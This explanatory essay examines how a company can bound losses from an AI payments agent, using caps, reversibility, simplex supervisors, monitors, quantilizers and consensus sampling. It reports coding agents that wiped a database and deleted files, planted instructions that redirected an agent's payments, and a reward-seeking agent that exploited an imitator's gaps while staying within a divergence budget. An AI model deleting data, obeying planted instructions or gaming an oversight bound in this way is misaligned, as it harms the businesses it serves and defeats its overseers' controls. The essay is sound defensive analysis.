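Suppose a lender accepts coins as security, values them at this exchange's price and lends up to 75 per cent of that value. The buyer pledges the 333 coins, which the lender values at 1,500,000 dollars. The buyer borrows 1,125,000 against them and disappears with 125,000 more than the coins cost. Other traders then sell coins to the exchange until the price returns to 2,000, which earns them about 333,000. The lender's coins are now worth 667,000, so it has lost about 458,000, which equals the combined gains of the buyer and the other traders. The product of the reserves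 stayed constant throughout, and everyone's accounts balance.

A proof that the exchange preserves the product would be correct, but it would not help the lender, who needs the price to reflect what coins sell for elsewhere. A limit on how much buyers can spend could support that premise. At a lending ratio of 75 per cent, the trick is profitable only if f is above one third, so the buyer needs more than about 667,000 dollars at once. Lenders might once have assumed that few people could raise that much. Flash loans undermined that assumption. They need no security, because the program cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays before it ends.

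In February 2020 an attacker used such a loan against bZx, a lending service on the Ethereum network. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ether and spent 900 of it on sUSD, a coin meant to be worth one dollar, which drove up the price bZx relied on. The attacker then bought far more sUSD elsewhere at close to its normal price, pledged all the sUSD as collateral and borrowed about 6,800 ether against it at the inflated price. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker kept about 2,400 ether, then worth more than 600,000 dollars.

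### Whether AI agents are easier to bound than people

Suppliers can use AI agents too. A company can run a language model thousands of times and look for regularities in its behaviour, whereas it can't rerun a clerk's working day. Any regularities it finds would support premise (e), that suppliers and fraudsters stay within the modelled behaviour, only if the same regularities also held for models the company doesn't choose.

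Vernon Smith's experiments, published in 1962, revealed one of the best-established regularities about human traders. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both announce prices, and each knows only what the good is worth to them. Within a few rounds, prices usually approach the level at which supply equals demand. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all controlled by the same model. They did ten runs each with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

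None of the markets converged fully. In the fifth round, the typical deviation from the equilibrium price was 3.5 per cent in Smith's human market, 11.7 per cent with GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 28.1 per cent with Gemini. Only the GPT-5.4 mini market improved steadily, as the human market did. GPT-5.4's agents kept raising or lowering offers by one cent, and many rounds ended before they agreed on a trade. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades.

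The rules of a market matter as much as the model. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four models the same values and costs under five sets of trading rules. The table shows the percentage of the possible gains from trade that each combination achieved:

| Model | Sealed bids, cleared centrally | Double auction | Sellers post prices | Buyers post prices | Bargaining in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
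| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 89.1 | 74.8 | 85.8 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3 | 80.4 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 54.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 81.4 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 35.2 | 68.2 | 59.8 | 81.0 |

Gemini produced near-perfect markets under central clearing but not in the double auction, so testing it only under central clearing would have been misleading. Central clearing worked well for three of the four models because, as Chupilkin explains, the clearing rule does most of the matching of buyers with sellers. The rule also guarantees that no buyer pays more than they bid, whichever model is bidding, because it sets each price between a bid and an ask. The share of possible gains from trade that the market achieves still depends on the bids.

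Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern when agents had to pair up, as schools do with pupils. Central matching rules generally gave more stable and efficient results than free negotiation. Some of these rules are strategy-proof, which means that nobody can gain by misstating their preferences. However, a strategy-proof rule called top trading cycles didn't always produce more truthful answers than a rule without that property. The theorem that agents can't gain by misstating their preferences still holds, but it doesn't determine whether they state them truthfully.

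Behaviour can also change when the other participants change. In Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues' *Machine Spirits* (2026), six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays a dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so the price is

(average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is what the dividends justify. A bubble here means a price above 300 for at least three periods. When all six agents used the same model, four of the 15 models tested produced a bubble in every run, one in 40 per cent of runs, and ten in none. Saxena and colleagues then built a market from six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs that differed only in their random seed.

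The software in this experiment rejects forecasts above 1,000, so the price can never exceed (1,000 + 3) / 1.05, or about 955. This bound holds for every model, but it excludes very little. In markets made up of the model OLMO-Think, the highest price averaged about 954, sixteen times what the dividends justify. A tighter bound, based on how models forecast when they trade only with copies of themselves, failed in the mixed market. Two of that market's members, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, forecast 60 or very close to it among copies. If both had kept forecasting 60 in the mixed market, the price could not have passed 660, but the observed prices went well above that.

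Both models adapted to the agents around them. When Saxena and colleagues placed either one among five trend-following agents, it began at 60 and then started to follow the trend too. Gemini-3-Flash earned more this way than GPT-5 Mini and made the price swings worse, while GPT-5 Mini dampened them. The Lucas critique therefore applies to these models too, even though nobody altered or retrained them.

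Some biases appear in many models. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) let agents shop for customers and found that every model favoured the first offer it received, typically by a factor of 10 to 30 over later ones. Resistance to manipulation varied much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake credentials and planted instructions, while planted instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how large a price premium a seller's marketing cue can offset. It reports that shopping agents built on different models respond in partly the same ways, and that they too strongly prefer whatever comes first.

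It can be hard to predict the size of such a bias in one setting from its size in another. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) swapped the order of two conflicting documents on a page of search results. The effect was detectable in nine of ten models and ranged from 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the agents received all the documents in full at the start, the effect was undetectable in nine of the ten. A shared bias is also a poor basis for a guarantee because a fraudster can exploit it by answering first and because it makes many agents fail together.

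Research on price-fixing gives no simple rule about mixed markets either. The theoretical model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that agents find it harder to keep prices high when some are less patient than others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) mixed models from different companies and found that variety in itself doesn't reduce collusion. The tendency to collude depends on the particular model, and a single participant can determine the level of prices or their stability. The results are compatible because the first paper concerns differences in patience and the second differences in vendor. Struski and colleagues add that high prices are weak evidence of collusion among agents that may not reach competitive prices even without colluding.

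Negotiating agents can reach agreement almost every time and still lose much of the possible gain. The supply-chain agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time, but took about three rounds where ideally rational bargainers would need 1.25. After accounting for the cost of delay, they achieved 66.2 per cent of the possible gains, against 96.4 per cent for ideal bargainers, and the results differed between stronger and weaker models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested negotiation over real goods in a marketplace for its employees, with Claude agents on both sides. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 people took part in December 2025, and those with weaker agents got worse prices without noticing. A company therefore can't rely on its staff to notice when a supplier's agent is outbargaining the company's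 agent.

### Premise (e) and the payments agent

The company can establish premise (e) only where software makes the excluded behaviour impossible. A supplier can't make the payment tool accept an unlisted account number, and a thief can't draw more from the company's account than the bank allows. These limits hold for people and for every AI model, including future ones.

They don't determine who controls a listed account, which is what the seller's guarantee is about. To cover this, the seller should state the set B in plain words, for instance "nobody takes over a supplier's mailbox and telephone line together, and no two of its employees collude". The company can then ask insurers and other companies how often this fails, and use the answer as a dated failure rate, since fraudsters will adapt to whatever checks become common.

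Suppose they report one failure per supplier every 1,000 years. With 256 suppliers, the chance of at least one failure in a given month is about 2 per cent, roughly twenty times the risk stated on the seller's certificate. The company should expect a failure about every four years, so it also needs to know how much money could leave the account before anyone notices, which is the subject of premise (f).

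## Adding limits where the domain supplies none

A car's tyres limit how fast its speed can change, but the payments agent can empty its account with a single bank transfer. The company can partly make up for the lack of a physical limit by programming its own limits, such as caps, delays and permissions that expire. It can then use these to try to establish premise (f), that losses stay limited until someone notices.

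### A cap and a deadline

Suppose the payment tool refuses any transfer that would bring the total for the past 24 hours above 10,000 euros. Suppose also that the company notices any misdirected payment and stops the agent within three days. A fraud can then cost at most

10,000 × 3 = 30,000 euros.

The calculation doesn't depend on how fraudsters behave, so it holds even if a thief controls everything the language model writes. It requires the three days, as well as premises (a) and (b), because software has to enforce the cap.

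Small details can break such a bound. If the cap resets at midnight, a three-day period that starts at noon covers parts of four calendar days, and the loss can reach 40,000 euros. A cap also fails if several agents check it separately. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000 and exceed it by spending at the same moment. If they have already spent $60,000, each can see that $40,000 remains and spend $30,000, which brings the total to $120,000. A single payment tool prevents this if it reserves the money before sending it.

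The assumption that theft will be detected within three days is harder to secure. If a thief has taken over a supplier's account, the bank statement looks normal, and the supplier may not complain until the invoice is 30 days overdue. By then the loss could be 300,000 euros. A thief could also take 50 euros a day, too little for anyone to investigate, and collect 36,500 euros in two years without coming near the cap. The three-day assumption depends on how people behave, so it needs evidence.

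Two designs rely less on someone noticing a theft. In the first, the agent's permission to use the bank expires after a day unless a person renews it. A thief who steals the permission can then take at most 10,000 euros, even if nobody ever discovers the theft. Automatic renewal would remove this limit. In the second, the tool adds up all payments that suppliers haven't yet confirmed receiving, and refuses any payment that would bring the sum above 30,000 euros. If confirmations stop arriving, payments eventually stop too, so slow detection delays payments instead of increasing losses. The confirmations have to come through a channel that the thief doesn't control, such as a telephone number from the original contract.

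A cap in euros doesn't limit other kinds of harm. The agent could email the company's accounts to a competitor without spending anything. Limiting it to one message an hour wouldn't help, because one message can contain all of them.

Rate limits work better against deletion, which can happen faster than anyone can react. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that a coding agent had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another agent that allegedly deleted that many files in that time. A limit of ten files a minute would have held that loss to 20 files. The limit has to count files rather than commands, since a single command can delete a whole folder.

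### Which actions can be undone

The company has less need to prevent an action that it can reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact reversal. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever wants to restore it must be able to do so without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

A bank transfer fails the second requirement, because the money comes back only if the recipient or the recipient's bank cooperates. A sent message fails the third. Even a file on the company's own server can fail the first. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased months of work. A backup protects against this only if it works and the agent can't reach it.

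Waghmare and Sufi drafted a register of 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that do more than read, the register labels 115 as irreversible. These labels are rough. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI system, and only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the register. Most of the others rated the tool as harder to undo than the register did.

Restoring a file can also do damage. In the experiments, replacing an edited file with a saved copy erased anything a colleague had added after the copy was saved. Merging the two versions preserved the colleague's work if the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes.

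When an action cannot be exactly reversed, some systems compensate for it instead, for example by requesting a refund. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It also warns that an agent may repeat an irreversible action after a restart. For example, the payments agent could pay an invoice twice, unless the tool gives each payment a number and never sends two payments with the same number.

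Delaying an action keeps it reversible until the delay ends. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that changes only a copy of the agent's files and holds outgoing messages and other external actions in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks the whole task, then either releases all the changes and actions or discards them all. This catches combinations of steps that look harmless one at a time, such as when an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises it and posts the summary to colleagues.

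On 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. A perfect score on 45 tasks shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that Cordon stops at least 93.6 per cent of similar violations. Half of all rollbacks took less than about 4 milliseconds. Once Cordon has released a message or a payment, it can only record what happened and help people compensate for it.

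### Running an untrusted controller with a backup

A simplex architecture is a standard way for control engineers to use a controller they can't verify. The advanced controller runs only while a simple, verified backup could still keep the system safe. According to *ADMITBench* (2026), the black-box version extends this to controllers whose internals nobody can inspect.

Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. The supervisor works as follows:

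1. Before each action, it calculates every state that the action could lead to.
2. If all of these states are in R, it allows the action.
3. Otherwise it switches to the backup. This still works, because the current state is in R.

So a system that starts in R never leaves it. The proof requires a verified backup and a sound model of a single step, but no assumptions about the advanced controller. The supervisor in the braking example works this way.

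*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such ideas to language-model agents, whose failures come more from faulty reasoning than from broken hardware. The source of the failure shouldn't matter, though, since the proof holds whatever the advanced controller does. The difficulty is that many domains have no good backup.

| Situation | Backup | What the backup can't do |
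|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | Brake to a stop | Prevent another car from hitting it from behind |
| Aircraft in flight | Fly to a runway and land | Work without enough fuel |
| Database | Return to the last saved state | Keep later changes, or erase copies that others have made |
| Payment in the queue | Hold it for a person | Avoid a late fee |
| Payment already sent | Ask the bank to recall it | Recover money that the thief has withdrawn |
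| Message already sent | Send a correction | Make the reader forget it |

For the payments agent, the backup is to send nothing more and give the queue to a person. R then consists of the states in which the money already at risk is no more than the company can afford to lose. If u is the sum of unconfirmed payments, the supervisor allows a new payment of a euros only if

u + a ≤ 30,000.

This is the cap on unconfirmed payments again, so that cap is a simplex design.

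The method does not help with confidential messages. A backup cannot restore secrecy, so the supervisor would have to recognise every harmful message before it was sent, which the backup was supposed to make unnecessary.

A system can also use the simplex design without having its formal guarantees. *ADMITBench* separates a language model that proposes industrial actions from an independent evaluator that accepts or rejects them, and it states that its own design lacks those guarantees. A buyer who is told that an agent has a simplex architecture should ask for the definition of R and for the proof that the backup works everywhere in R.

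### Monitors that notice too late

A runtime monitor checks whether a guarantee's assumptions still hold. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that engineers validated for certain levels of visibility and sensor quality. On the road, the vehicle has to detect when visibility falls below those levels and work out what that means for safe driving.

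The alarm also has to leave enough time to act:

time to notice + time to react < time until the harm.

Fog usually meets this condition. If the car can see only 30 metres ahead, the earlier stopping formula gives a maximum speed of about 18 m/s, and the car can slow down as the fog thickens. Ice may not meet it. A monitor that measures the road's grip only when the car brakes will detect the ice too late for the car to stop.

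Suppose the seller's certificate assumes that 1 invoice in 10,000 is forged, so the company expects 0.2 forgeries a month. A monitor raises an alarm if staff discover two or more in one month. At the assumed rate, it would raise a false alarm about once every five years. If the true rate rises tenfold, there is still a 41 per cent chance of no alarm in the first month. The real chance is higher, because the monitor counts only the forgeries that people recognise, and the company loses money on those that nobody recognises in time.

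It is safer to check a condition before acting on it. Waghmare and Sufi's specification lets an agent treat a file change as reversible only after the software confirms that a backup exists. If that check fails, the change counts as irreversible again.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Caps and backups limit the effects of actions. The company can also limit how far an agent's choices depart from those of someone it trusts. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random among the best of the actions a trusted person might take.

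Let D(a) be the probability that an experienced clerk takes action a. The quantilizer ranks the clerk's possible actions by how useful they seem, keeps the best fraction q of the probability, and draws one action from that part. If q is 0.01, it draws from the top 1 per cent. The probability of each action it keeps is D(a)/q, so that the total is 1, and the probability of every other action is zero. (An action on the boundary gets only what is left over.) The quantilizer's distribution Q therefore satisfies

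Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q.

If the clerk's action causes a disaster with probability 1 in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 1 in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action seems useful enough to be in the top 1 per cent. Nobody has to specify which actions are disastrous or why. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, adds that quantilizing is the optimal strategy for limiting harm in this way.

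A similar bound applies to the common practice of drawing n answers from a language model and using the one that scores highest. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n, so its probability is at most n times D(a). Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore multiplies the risk by at most 100.

The bound weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a theft requires adding a payee, raising a limit and then sending the money. The clerk takes each step with probability 1 in 100, so the whole sequence has probability 1 in a million. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer that ranks each step highest can take all three with certainty, which makes the theft certain. In general, quantilizing n steps separately can make a sequence up to 1/qⁿ times as likely as it is for the clerk, which here is 100³, or a million.

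If one bad step is enough to cause harm, the risks add up across steps. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can multiply the base risk of each step by up to 100. If it makes 2,000 payments a month, each with a base risk of at most 1 in a million, its monthly risk could be up to 20 per cent.

Choosing a whole plan at once multiplies the bound on expected harm by 1/q only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to choosing a policy for a finite set of states with known probabilities and gives an efficient algorithm for it, but the payments agent doesn't have known probabilities.

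The bound also requires a known base risk. To keep the monthly risk below 1 in 1,000 with q = 0.01, the clerk's risk must be below 5 in a billion per payment. By the rule of three, showing this would take 600 million error-free payments, or 25,000 years of the company's business. A comparison with the clerk is easier to defend. On the same invoices, the agent is at most 100 times as likely as the clerk to pay a thief, and both risks rise if fraudsters improve.

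Hidden benefits can also undermine the guarantee. Suppose the clerk takes each of two actions once in 1,000 cases, and one has a hidden gain of a million euros while the other has a hidden loss of a million. The clerk's average hidden loss is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might choose the losing action every time. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilization gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits are limited, and none when hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited.

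Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a flawed goal. An agent trained to maximise that goal exploited the flaw in all three, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of people on one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

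### When the trusted policy is itself a model

Nobody can write down D for a real clerk, so the company would have to train a model to imitate the clerk, and the bound would then apply to the imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the clerk. Suppose the clerk never pays an unlisted account, but the imitation does so once in a million payments because its training data can't rule it out. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero Kullback–Leibler divergence from it but infinite divergence from the clerk.

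An agent that maximises a reward has a reason to look for such gaps. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data. When something simple happens for the first time, the imitator still assigns some probability to people now following a simple new rule. The agent can then switch to a near-optimal policy for its flawed reward while diverging little from the imitator. More training data hardly helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

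No computer can run that imitator, so they also tried an ordinary language model, Mixtral, in its place. An agent played a teacher and earned a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed budget. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a middling score. With a budget of 10, it did this less reliably. A budget of 10 is enough for the agent to always do something that Mixtral would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers say nothing even that often.

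The agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few replies, and staying silent after that added almost no divergence. Longer conversations therefore had a lower divergence per token but were no less strange. A developer who reports only the divergence per token could miss this, so a buyer should ask for the total divergence.

Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any still plausible model of the clerk assigns it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the clerk. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and using one would limit how far the agent could improve on the people it imitates.

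### Later bounds on departure

In five test environments, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) finds that limiting changes in which states an agent visits works better than limiting changes in its individual actions. It also proves that limits on actions generally can't guarantee any improvement in the true objective. A payments agent could make only ordinary payments and still bring about an unusual state, such as an empty account on payday.

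*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) handles the unknown base risk using records of the safe policy's results. The user states an acceptable risk, and the method finds a limit, β, on the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking any action to the safe policy's. It enforces this limit by rejecting some of the new policy's choices. The guarantee holds for a finite number of records. In some experiments on designing molecules, moderate limits also improved results because the agent wasted fewer attempts.

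Prinster and colleagues assume that the environment doesn't change, which is doubtful when fraudsters are involved. Rare harms also require a lot of data, because the standard technique they build on counts the next, unseen case as a failure. Even with no departure from the safe policy, certifying a risk of 5 in 10 million would take about 2 million error-free payments, or 83 years.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, need no single trusted policy. They assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

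(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it returns no answer. The risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

Suppose one of three models always tries to pay a thief, and the other two would do so once in a million cases. With s = 2, each attempt has a 1 in a million chance of paying the thief, so the risk over ten attempts is at most 1 in 100,000. This protects well against a model that someone has secretly tampered with, but not against a forged invoice that fools all three. Kalai and colleagues also warn that the bound applies to one prompt at a time and that even harmless models may agree too rarely to give an answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers, but the payments company has little need for it because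 it can send unanswered invoices to a person.

### What premise (f) costs

Imposed limits can also block honest payments. At 2,000 payments a month, the agent makes about 100 each working day, so a daily cap of 10,000 euros is enough only if the average invoice is 100 euros or less. If the average is 1,000 euros, the cap has to be at least 100,000, and three days of undetected fraud could then cost 300,000. A cap on unconfirmed payments has the same problem, because if suppliers take five working days to confirm, the company needs a cap of at least 500,000 euros to keep paying on time. Any limit that lets all honest payments through also allows a loss as large as the company's normal spending in the time it takes to detect fraud, so the best way to reduce the possible loss without blocking those payments is to check sooner.

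Approvals take people's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs through one of their safeguards and found that it would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run. It would have stopped for approval in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a specific action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule. But 11 of the 29 depended on treating any website visit as a possible leak. The company could keep the number of approvals low by requiring them only for new suppliers and recent changes of bank details, but a thief who had taken over an old account would avoid them.

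The company can establish premise (f) for money. It needs one enforced cap, a permission that expires, and regular checks that would reveal a misdirected payment within a known time. Suppose the cap is 10,000 euros a day and the company discovers fraud within three days. If a supplier's safeguards fail about once every four years, as in the earlier estimate, the average loss is at most about 7,700 euros a year. The company can compare this with the cost of employing a clerk, even though it can't confirm the seller's figure of 1 in 1,000.

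Such a calculation is impossible for confidential information, because a leaked message cannot be taken back and nobody can say how much harm it might do. The safest limit in this case is to give the agent only the records it needs to pay the day's invoices.
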